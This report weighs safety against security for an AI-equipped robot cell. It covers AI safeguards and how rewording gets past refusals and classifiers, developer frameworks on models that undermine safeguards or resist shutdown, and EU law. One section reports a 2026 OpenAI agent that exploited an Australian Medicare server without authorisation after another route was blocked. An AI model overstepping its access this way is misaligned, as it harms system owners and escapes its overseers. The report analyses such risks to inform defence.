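Security software on an office computer usually kills a program that starts behaving like malware. The cell's planning software is a real-time task, meaning a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. It might send the motors a new speed every 10 milliseconds. If the security software kills it in the middle of a movement, the result depends on what the motors do when the commands stop.

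Some motor controllers keep running at the last speed they received. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second and the planning software takes two seconds to restart, the arm could travel 2 metres uncontrolled. A watchdog timer prevents this by cutting the power when it hasn't received a command for, say, 50 milliseconds. The arm moves 5 cm in that time before it starts to brake. With the watchdog, killing the task is safe in the cell because it stops the arm, and the arm is safe there when stopped.

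For equipment with no safe stopped state, such as the balanced pendulum, shutting down the controller causes an accident, so designers have to choose among poorer options. They can switch to a simple backup controller, if they've built one that the same intruder can't reach. They can let the suspect task continue under restrictions, cutting its network connection and limiting the speeds it can request, as the monitor on the rover did. Or they can keep it running just long enough to bring the equipment to a state where stopping is safe. Each option leaves an intruder's code with some control for a while, so the restrictions need as much testing as the original controller.

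False alarms make the choice harder. Suppose the security software checks the planning task once a minute and wrongly reports an intrusion on 1 check in 1,000. It makes 480 checks in an eight-hour shift, so it will stop the arm unnecessarily about every second day. After a month, someone will probably switch the software off. An owner might therefore have the system restrict the task and notify a technician when an alarm is weak, and stop the arm only on strong evidence.

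The worst case is an intruder in the monitor itself. If the intruder shuts the monitor down, the last protection is gone unless losing the monitor's signal cuts power to the arm, and the builders should certainly wire it that way. But an intruder who controls the monitor can keep sending the signal that everything is well. The watchdog can't detect this, because it only checks that the program is running. Only something outside the monitor, such as the mat or a person at the red button, can then stop the arm.

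### What the AI safety specification adds

Builders of a cell that contains a neural network might expect to find instructions in the planned ISO/IEC 22440 series, which follows TR 5469. Its scope covers such a cell because it includes using conventional technology to make a system with AI safe. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples of application.

The published descriptions of the three parts say little about security. The scope of Part 3, as given by the British Standards Institution (BSI), includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". The scope of Part 2, in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, has the same wording. Part 1 contains the requirements, but the abstract DIN publishes for it doesn't mention security. An earlier plan for a single document, which Serbia's national standards institute still lists, combined requirements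 and guidance and included the wording on threats. The split seems to have left security in the guidance and examples, though the full text of Part 1 may yet contain a clause on it.

The series is not finished. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian institute, and all three parts were still on Belliardi's list of work in progress in late May. Until they are published, the builders can use TR 5469 for the jacket that hides a technician from the camera, and IEC 62443 for the intruder who changes the stop distance. If the contractor uses the jacket and changes the stop distance at the same time, his attack is one of the two purely hostile combinations in the fault tree, and no single document available to the builders covers all of it.

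## Safeguards on general-purpose AI models

The builders can draw a fault tree for the robot cell because the arm can hurt people in only a few ways. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can cause harm in far more ways than anyone could list. The same model may draft a contract, explain a chemical reaction and write code that breaks into a website. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures that stop the model from helping people do harm or taking harmful actions itself.

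Suppose the workshop's owner connects such a model to the cell as an assistant. Technicians type questions, and the assistant reads the monitor's diagnostics, searches the manuals and drafts changes to the settings. Because it can act through software tools as well as answer questions, engineers call it an agent. It has four safeguards:

- *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
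- A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that screens requests and answers, and blocks the ones it rates as harmful.
- *Tool limits* restrict the programs, files and networks the agent can reach.
- *Activity monitoring* records what the agent does and alerts a person, or stops the agent, when something looks wrong.

### Safety function or security control

| Safeguard | Harm it prevents in the workshop | Who or what could defeat it | How to test it | Closest category |
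|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The assistant explains how to switch on the bypass unnoticed | A user who rephrases the request; later training that weakens the refusals | Collections of harmful requests, then red-team exercises | Security control |
| Misuse classifier | The explanation reaches the user because the model did not refuse | A user who disguises the request; a topic missing from the classifier's training | Missed requests and false alarms on labelled examples, then red-team exercises | Security control, built like a safety function |
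| Tool limits | The assistant shortens the stop distance | An intruder who steals wider access; an owner who grants too much | An attempt at every forbidden action | Both |
| Activity monitoring | A harmful series of actions continues | An agent that works faster than people respond; actions missing from the log | Staged incidents with a timed response | Both if it stops the agent in time |

Refusal training is the safeguard least like a safety function, because a refusal comes from the same model that might cause the harm. If the model fails to recognise a dangerous request, it has no separate mechanism to catch the mistake.

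The model also has limited information. As Singhal points out, it can refuse misuse that it recognises in a request, but it cannot check the user's purpose or what other software does with its answer. The former contractor and a technician who needs to calibrate the arm might both ask how to switch on the bypass, in exactly the same words. A login can distinguish them better than the model can, unless the contractor has stolen one.

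Refusals can also be weakened by accident. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice in reply to unrelated prompts. A customer who retrains a model for an innocent purpose might damage its safeguards without noticing, so refusal tests should be repeated after any retraining.

A misuse classifier looks more like the cell's stop function. It has an input, a decision rule and a way to block the result, which correspond to the sensor, logic unit and final element. But its decision rule is a trained model, and people attempting misuse will look for wording that gets past it.

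A classifier's false alarms also matter, because the owner may loosen the classifier to stop complaints about them, much as the production manager wanted a shorter stop distance. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

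Limits on the assistant's tools depend less than other safeguards on whether anyone intends harm. If the assistant's connection to the monitor can only read data, the assistant can't change the stop distance, whether the cause is a model error, a technician's mistake or a hostile instruction hidden in a manual. The limit has to be in the connection itself, because the model may fail to follow an instruction not to change settings. Testers can try every forbidden action, although they may overlook indirect routes. For example, an assistant that can't write to the monitor might still draft a wrong setting that a busy technician approves.

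Whether activity monitoring counts as a safety function depends on the response time. If the assistant takes an action every two seconds and the technician on call needs ten minutes to respond, the assistant can take 300 more actions after the alarm. This monitoring helps investigators, but it is a safety function only if the harm takes longer than ten minutes to develop. An automatic cut-off would be faster than the technician.

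The designers must then define a safe state for the agent, which is less obvious than the arm's. An agent that stops halfway through updating ten settings may leave the cell with a combination nobody has tested. One solution is to prepare all ten changes separately and apply them together, so a stop at any point leaves the old settings in place.

### What a safety engineer would ask of a guardrail

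Developers often call safeguards on AI models "guardrails". The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether that idea is too simple, and how safety engineering could provide more specific and detailed ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. Engineers know where a road guardrail is and roughly what speed and weight of vehicle it can hold, but few safeguards on AI models have a comparable specification.

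Guide 51's order for reducing risk is a good starting point for classifying safeguards on general-purpose AI models. The first step is to remove the hazard, which might mean leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data or not connecting the assistant to the stop distance. Protective devices come second and include classifiers, monitors and cut-offs. Instructions to the user, such as usage policies, come last.

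Refusal training is hard to place in this order. It is part of the model's design, which would put it first, but clever wording or further training can defeat it. A cautious engineer would therefore treat it as a protective device that can fail.

Safety engineers would also ask how independent the layers are. Suppose refusal training misses 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 2%. If their misses are independent, 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets past both (0.05 × 0.02). If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model's refusal training, 1 in 50 does, or 20 times as many. The misses could overlap like this if the developer trained both on similar examples. A read-only connection doesn't interpret language, so it would still protect the stop distance.

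Each safeguard also needs a stated failure mode. If the computer running the classifier crashes, the assistant could either answer without screening or stop answering. A security team would probably prefer that it stop, which is usually safe in the workshop because technicians have paper manuals. But if the arm has pinned someone's hand and a colleague asks the assistant how to release the brake, a classifier that blocks every question about moving the arm near a person would withhold urgently needed instructions. The owner should therefore post the brake-release instructions beside the arm, so that nobody's rescue depends on the assistant.

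### Testing an agent over time

Checking one answer at a time reveals little about an agent, because harm may come from a series of actions that each look reasonable. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on how to validate such systems, which they selected from 4,767 records. They describe five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing:

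- The same starting point can lead to different actions, so testers have to define how much variation is acceptable.
- Failures often come from the way the model, its memory, its tools and its users interact, even when each part passes its own tests.
- Goals such as "use tools safely" are too vague to check without more precise limits.
- Websites, outside services and people change in ways that a fixed test setup doesn't capture.
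- Behaviour can drift after release as the agent's memory, software and tasks change.

The last problem, whether evidence stays valid over time, receives the least attention. Mirto and colleagues assigned each paper to one of five subjects, and 105 were mainly about an agent's behaviour, while only 14 were about this problem. The owner of the cell could find many ways to score the assistant before installing it, but much less guidance on when those scores are no longer valid.

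The other three subjects are safety, regulation and systems with several agents. Security has no category of its own, so the totals don't separate research on attackers from research on accidents. The counts measure the amount of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer chose the papers. About 80% of them date from 2025 or 2026, so the shortage of work on long-term validity may partly reflect how new the field is.

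### Singhal's verdict on developers' frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to particular safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. Singhal argues that these documents describe security, judged by reference, scope and end state, even when their titles use the word "safety".

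The developer of a general-purpose AI model sets the thresholds, chooses the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. A safeguard counts as successful if the model stays within the developer's limits. Some categories in the frameworks concern harm to the public, such as biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but Singhal notes that developers assess even these by what the model can do and how tightly they contain it, not by how much risk society accepts.

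The other step concerns the rest of the system, because risk comes from the model together with the people who deploy and use it and the tools connected to it. Controls on the model alone are therefore not enough to show that the overall risk is tolerable. In the workshop, the developer could meet every commitment in its framework, but the technicians would still be in danger if the owner gave the assistant permission to change the stop distance.

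Singhal argues that stricter limits would not solve this, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems with complex interactions and little slack. Agents that pass work to each other through chains of tools can have both properties, and each new safeguard makes the system more complex. A flaw in one model's training also reaches every product that uses the model, just as one exploit can affect every cell running the same software.

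The passages Singhal quotes from the frameworks support much of this, but not all. OpenAI's framework covers whether a model might "act to undermine safeguards placed on it", which would breach the developer's own limits. Google DeepMind's covers models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That is also a breach, but a safety engineer would worry about it too, because operators might be unable to stop the system.

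Meta's framework commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk. Meta consults outside specialists when it identifies possible catastrophes, but Singhal argues that the company still decides what is acceptable. Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry require a strong argument that certain autonomous systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Such an argument would resemble a safety case, but it would cover the model's conduct rather than the whole deployment.

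OpenAI treats a model's ability to copy itself as a concern whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative. Singhal objects that this leaves out the person who gave the instructions. This objection is less convincing from a safety engineer's point of view. The person's identity matters when investigators want to know who was responsible, but hazard analysis routinely includes dangerous events regardless of who started them. For example, the monitor has to stop the arm whether a technician, an intruder or a software bug set it moving.

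Defenders of the frameworks can point out that the frameworks name harms to society and that developers are not the only ones writing rules. The EU's AI Act measures the systemic risk of general-purpose models by its consequences across society. It requires providers to assess and reduce that risk during development, release and use. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for doing so. Singhal also grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk, and that a model's capabilities are a reasonable starting point. The paper makes a claim about what the safeguards should be called and leaves open how well they work.

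Another reply is that functional safety engineers also assess single components. A supplier can show that a monitor meets a safety integrity level under stated conditions, and the builders then have to show that the complete cell is safe. Assessing a model separately is therefore a normal first step. The gap that Singhal identifies is in the next step, where somebody has to combine the developer's evidence with the tools, users and surroundings of a particular deployment. For the assistant, the developer could help by stating the assumptions behind its tests, for example that the model would never have write access to safety settings.

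Letting AI developers judge their own safeguards is harder to defend. The manufacturer of a robot cell also makes many of its own estimates, but it measures them against failure limits published by a standards committee, and assessors check its work. A developer that sets its own threshold and grades its own safeguards has shown that it followed its policy, but outsiders would need more evidence to conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable.

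In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Singhal, refocused it on national security and crime. In the title of its press release, the government presented "tackling AI security risks" as a way to "unleash growth", so its stated reasons were economic as well as protective. The new name fits a distinction between safety and security based on intent, because criminals and hostile states act deliberately. Singhal interprets the renaming as an open acknowledgement of the shift towards security. However, the name is weak evidence about the work itself, since a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon measures the same thing under either name.

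### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

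OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

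According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the agent was an internal model in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Safeguards that a developer doesn't add until just before release cannot protect anyone from a model that reaches the internet during training.

For Services Australia this was a security incident. Someone else's software had exploited a vulnerability and run commands on the agency's server without permission. Under Bishop's definition it was a breach whether or not anybody intended it. The agency had to confirm the vulnerability, fix it and find out what had been taken, just as it would after a criminal attack.

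For OpenAI, the incident was a safety failure in Lin and colleagues' sense of AI safety, because its system caused harm that nobody at the company is known to have intended. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and proposed working with Australia on AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". The incident was not a failure of *functional* safety in the strict sense, since nobody was at risk of injury and no equipment had to reach a safe state.

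The breach shows a weakness in choosing an analysis method by intent alone. The agent's task was harmless, so a team looking for malicious users would have found no threat. But the agent behaved like an attacker in the way that matters for testing, by trying another route when one failed. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes Aviv Nahum, a security executive, who warned that agents can exploit configuration mistakes and keep pursuing a goal when the obvious route is blocked. He called for strong isolation and for controls that do not depend on the agent they contain. Safety engineers seek the same independence when they keep the cell's monitor separate from its neural network.

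OpenAI's fixes follow Guide 51's order fairly closely. Smalley and Greig report that the company blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and gave its agents stored copies of web pages. This removes the hazard as long as the block holds, because an agent that can reach only stored copies cannot send commands to a live government server. They also report OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. This claim is harder to rely on, because it comes from the developer and concerns something that did not happen. It also does not establish whether staff would have responded before the agent finished.

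OpenAI's security team had documented the June breach internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company had started looking for such cases after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff did not open the case until the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, according to Information Age.

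OpenAI's choice of what to disclose supports Singhal's point about who sets the standard, because the company wrote the disclosure criterion and applied it to its own agent. The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI decided that the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access", but Information Age describes an attempt to obtain non-public data there. The two accounts may differ only because the attempt failed.

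Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" even though he considered its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He was concerned that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious, which is how a safety engineer would reason about a near miss.

Australia plans an AI safety regulator whose rules would cover both AI security and functional safety. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments, which would reduce reliance on developers'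 own assessments. It is unclear whether OpenAI's breach broke any Australian law. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, and one option is an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

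## Who is answerable for a control on the line

Australia's planned rules concern the companies that develop AI models, but the robot cell involves more parties. One company may train the neural network, another may make the arm, and a third, called the integrator, may combine them with the sensors and the monitor. The workshop's owner then runs the cell. If the arm injures someone, each of them can blame a part that someone else made or a setting that someone else changed. EU law makes one of them answerable for the finished machine, whether a fault or an attacker made it dangerous.

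### Corruption as a safety problem

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. An annex lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service in the EU. Some of these are also security requirements. Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them "against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

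The cell's stop distance is safety-critical data. The manufacturer has to protect it from both a memory fault and the former contractor, so separating security from safety by intent doesn't change who is responsible.

The words "third parties" seem to leave out the technician who shortens the distance to please the production manager, but another requirement covers her. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and the design must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. The simplest way to comply is to use a monitor that rejects any value below 1.0 m, even from a technician with a valid login. The monitor would also stop an intruder with a stolen password from setting the distance to 0.2 m.

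If a machine has to run with a protective device bypassed, that mode must normally allow dangerous movement only while somebody holds down a control, and only in conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed. If a technician lets go of the control to walk away, the dangerous movement stops. An intruder who switches on the bypass remotely can't start that movement, provided the control is a physical one beside the machine.

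The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software, with each upload traceable for five years. The log's only purpose is to show national authorities that the machine complies. An owner who wants to use it to investigate an injury should get that use agreed in the purchase contract.

One clause lets security evidence count as safety evidence. If a machine is certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme, the authorities presume that it meets the safety requirements on protection against corruption and on control systems, as far as the certificate covers them.

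Attacks fit less easily into the risk assessment, in which the manufacturer must estimate the severity and probability of an injury. CENELEC's draft standard on corruption leaves out the probability that somebody will attempt an attack. A manufacturer following the draft would still have to estimate how likely an injury is once an attempt has begun.

### The request for a delay

Manufacturers' associations asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements by almost 11 months, to 11 December 2027, when the main obligations of a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, begin. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* summarises their case. The associations wanted to avoid two rounds of compliance. They put the cost of complying at more than €1 million for each platform architecture (a basic design that several machines share), and said some manufacturers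 faced an extra €5 million. The machine tool association CECIMO added in *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) that the relevant standards would not be available until late 2026.

The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions, the confederation argued that manufacturers had long known about the hazards of remote access, and that companies that had not yet prepared would not use extra time to do so. The cost figures come from the companies that would have to pay, and the unions were guessing at what those companies would do, so neither argument is easy to test. The complaint about standards is stronger because a manufacturer can't follow a standard that doesn't exist yet, although the legal requirement applies either way.

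The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 without granting the delay the associations wanted. The Swedish research institute RISE still gave 20 January 2027 as the application date in its autumn webinar, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*.

### When outsiders must examine the network

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. For a few categories, the European Union requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. These categories include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". They also include machines with such a system built in, though the notified body then assesses only that system.

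The cell's network is outside the safety function, so the builders can assess the cell themselves. If they buy the distance sensors and the monitor as separate products, the makers of those parts may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise the makers need a notified body to assess them.

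Suppose the builders now let the network trigger the stop. Whether they need a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the network isn't self-evolving because it stopped learning before it left the factory. On a broader reading, it is, because its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer. IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers considered the meaning unsettled.

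The broader reading, which counts frozen networks, has a good argument behind it. TR 5469 already expects a model to finish learning before it enters service in any role that can affect a safety function. Careful engineers would therefore put only frozen networks into a stop function, and if those didn't count, the EU's category would be almost empty. A court might still prefer the plain meaning of the words. That uncertainty gives builders another reason to leave the stop to the conventional monitor.

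### Article 15 and its new timetable

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The robustness provisions cover errors and faults, and suggest backups and fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity provisions cover attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The provider is therefore answerable if a jacket hides a technician from the network, whether the pattern does so by chance, which is a robustness problem, or because somebody designed it to, which is a cybersecurity problem.

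As of 27 July 2026, however, Article 15 is no longer due to apply directly to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex of product laws. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in other products, such as medical devices, must comply with the AI Act itself by the same date. For high-risk uses that don't depend on a product, such as sorting job applications, the deadline has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

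EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. It gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what the change affects. It also notes that the real effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

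The European Union's list of what the Commission must carry over includes Article 15 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 26, on the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, and Article 25, which requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The same omnibus added fines for breaking the supply-chain rules in Article 25, for systems that remain directly under the AI Act. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list, a machine builder will have to obtain the information from its AI supplier by contract.

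The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. A safety engineer could argue persuasively that the cell's network qualifies, because without it the monitor would have to act far more often. The manufacturer might answer that the network only saves time, by slowing the arm to avoid needless stops, but a manufacturer's description of a part doesn't change what happens when the part fails. A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment of the product it belongs to, so the network in this cell probably isn't high-risk even if it is a safety component.

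### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a digital connection, from baby monitors to factory equipment. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

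The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps only partly with Article 15 of the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the European Union treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers that part. Accuracy and robustness still need separate proof, because evidence that nobody can alter the network's weights does not show how often the network misses a crouching technician.

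For machines, that shortcut currently leads to an article that doesn't apply to them. The Commission could write a similar rule into the Machinery Regulation or leave manufacturers to prove the same thing twice. It may also issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). In July 2026, the Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act alone, with 67 practical examples, but it isn't binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

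| Date | What begins to apply | What it means for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer must report exploited vulnerabilities |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New cells must resist accidental and deliberate corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer must meet general security requirements and handle vulnerabilities after sale |
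| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Further duties if the network counts as high-risk |

### Vehicles and the 2015 Jeep recall

UN Regulation No. 155, which the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. The carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. It has to show how it deals with risks from its suppliers, and it can't meet the regulation by pointing out that a supplier wrote the vulnerable software. It also has to watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024.

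The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. Its regulators faced the problem in July 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter from *Wired* was driving it on a highway. From about ten miles away, they got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and cut the power from the engine to the wheels. The reporter had agreed to the demonstration but not to its details.

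Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. A recall is meant for safety defects such as faulty airbags. The manufacturer has to notify the regulator and every owner, repair the vehicle for free, and report how many owners have had the repair. Fiat Chrysler used the procedure but maintained that nobody had found a defect. The company said that it knew of no injuries or real attacks, and that the hack had taken rare skill and a long time to prepare.

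Its argument relies on the absence of attacks as evidence of low risk. That would be reasonable for a worn part, but not for an attack that two people have only just developed and that others may copy. In April 2016 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, proposed guidance under which a vulnerability could be a safety defect even if nobody had exploited it. It suggested weighing factors including the expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, which are almost the same as the factors in the attack feasibility score.

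Treating the vulnerability as a safety defect gave owners a right to the repair and let the regulator check the company's progress. But the procedure was slow for a security problem. By its own account to the regulator, Fiat Chrysler learned of a possible vulnerability in January 2014, 18 months before the recall. Shortly before the *Wired* article, it posted a software update that most owners would have had to find and install themselves. After the recall it mailed out USB sticks, and security experts complained that this taught people to plug in any device that arrived by post.

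The quickest protection came from Sprint, a mobile operator that had made neither the car nor the radio. Before the recall began, it blocked the route the researchers had used. The regulator also investigated Harman, which supplied the radios, to find out whether other makers' cars had the same weakness, and concluded that they did not. Owners sued, arguing that they had paid too much for a vulnerable car, but in 2022 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had no adequate evidence that they had lost money.

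### Who counts as the manufacturer

Unlike a Jeep, the cell doesn't carry a single brand, so the parties first have to work out which of them is the manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, an arm that can't do a specific job by itself is "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of the requirements the arm meets. The company that joins the arm to the conveyor, sensors and monitor is the manufacturer of the whole machine, so it signs the declaration of conformity and assumes responsibility for compliance.

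The integrator is usually the manufacturer. A workshop that buys the parts and assembles the cell for its own use is also a manufacturer, with the same duties, as is an importer that puts its own name on the product.

Somebody who later makes a "substantial modification" also takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the part they affect. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

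Suppose the owner replaces the arm with a faster one that needs more than 1.0 m to stop, and so has to add sensors and alter the monitor. This is a substantial modification, which makes the owner the manufacturer of the modified cell. If the owner instead connects the maintenance interface to the office network, the risk may rise just as much, because an intruder could then access the stop distance setting from any office computer. But this change may require no new protective device, in which case it would not be a substantial modification.

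Workplace law covers some of this gap. EU employers must provide suitable work equipment and maintain it so that it stays safe, whoever made it. An employer that ignored the manufacturer's instruction to keep the interface off the network would have a weak defence after an injury. The manufacturer would also have a weak defence if its instructions didn't mention networks, because somebody was likely to connect the interface.

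If the supplier sells the neural network to the integrator as a component, without placing it on the market as a safety component, the Machinery Regulation puts most duties on the integrator. Yet the integrator may know very little about the network. It can measure how often the network misses people in a test workshop, but not see which pictures the supplier left out of training.

### What each party must tell the next

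Often one party understands the threats at a site and another designed the stop. For process plants, IEC 61511 notes that suppliers may not know what an owner has connected to the safety system. For example, an integrator can choose a strong lock for the maintenance interface without knowing that the owner dismissed an angry contractor last month. The owner knows about the contractor but may not realise that the interface can change the stop distance.

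The table lists the information each party needs to pass on. It goes beyond what the law requires.

| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Network supplier | Integrator | Conditions the training pictures covered; miss rates for each posture; attacks tried in testing; a way to check that the weights are genuine |
| Arm maker | Integrator | Stopping distance at each speed and load; what the arm does when the power fails; how long security updates will continue |
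| Integrator | Owner | Why the stop distance is 1.0 m; who may change settings; which network connections the safety case allows; how to run the cell when disconnected |
| Owner | Integrator | Who can enter the workshop; network connections; new work clothes or layout; unexplained stops |
| Integrator | Both suppliers | Vulnerabilities in their parts; accidents and near misses; the role each part plays in protecting people |

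The most valuable entries are assumptions, because each party tends to think its own are too obvious to write down. For example, the network supplier may assume that people stand up, and the integrator may assume that only trained technicians have laptops.

Some of this exchange is compulsory or soon will be. The European Union requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks and any training they need. A machine must also show, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely, so an owner can check whether the cell is running the version the assessors approved. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a bought component must report it to the component's maker. If a vulnerability has been exploited, the manufacturer must also tell affected users about it and what they can do.

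Suppliers may withhold information because a full list of the patterns that fool a network would help an attacker as much as a safety team, or because they regard their training data as a trade secret. The parties can sometimes exchange a requirement instead of the details behind it, as when a carmaker specifies a targeted attack feasibility without revealing the rest of the vehicle. When a new flaw is discovered, the integrator can tell every owner to unplug the interface immediately and explain why after the patch is ready. This may seem secretive to safety engineers, who are used to publishing accident reports so that others can learn from them, but delaying the explanation protects the same people those reports are meant to protect.

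### Separate teams, a joint team or one owner

Even when a single company has the legal duty, its managers have to divide the work. Many companies have separate safety and security departments, which lets each one hire its own specialists, follow its own standards and criticise the other's work. But a control such as the bypass may appear on both departments' lists or on neither. Each department may also assume that the other has dealt with it, as the safety engineers did in Ladkin's example of the turbine with unprotected messages.

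A joint team makes such gaps less likely because its members analyse the same drawing together. They would probably find the seven combinations of accident and attack in the cell's fault tree that separate teams would miss. But specialists in a joint team can lose their independence. If the same manager sets both budgets, urgent security work may keep displacing safety work that looks less pressing, or the reverse. A small team may also have only one expert in failure rates and nobody able to challenge her.

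In the remaining arrangement, one named person is accountable for each control, and a safety engineer and a security engineer must both approve it. The accountable person doesn't need to be an expert in both fields, but must make sure the work happens, the two approvals cover the same version, and somebody decides when the engineers disagree.

The published evidence doesn't settle which arrangement is best. It consists mostly of investigations of single accidents and advice from experienced engineers, with few comparisons of companies that organise the work differently. Such a comparison would be hard to do well. Suppose plants with separate departments have one serious incident per 100 years of operation, and plants with joint teams have one per 200. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of operation from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical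 test. Companies with joint teams may also differ in other ways that affect safety, such as having more money.

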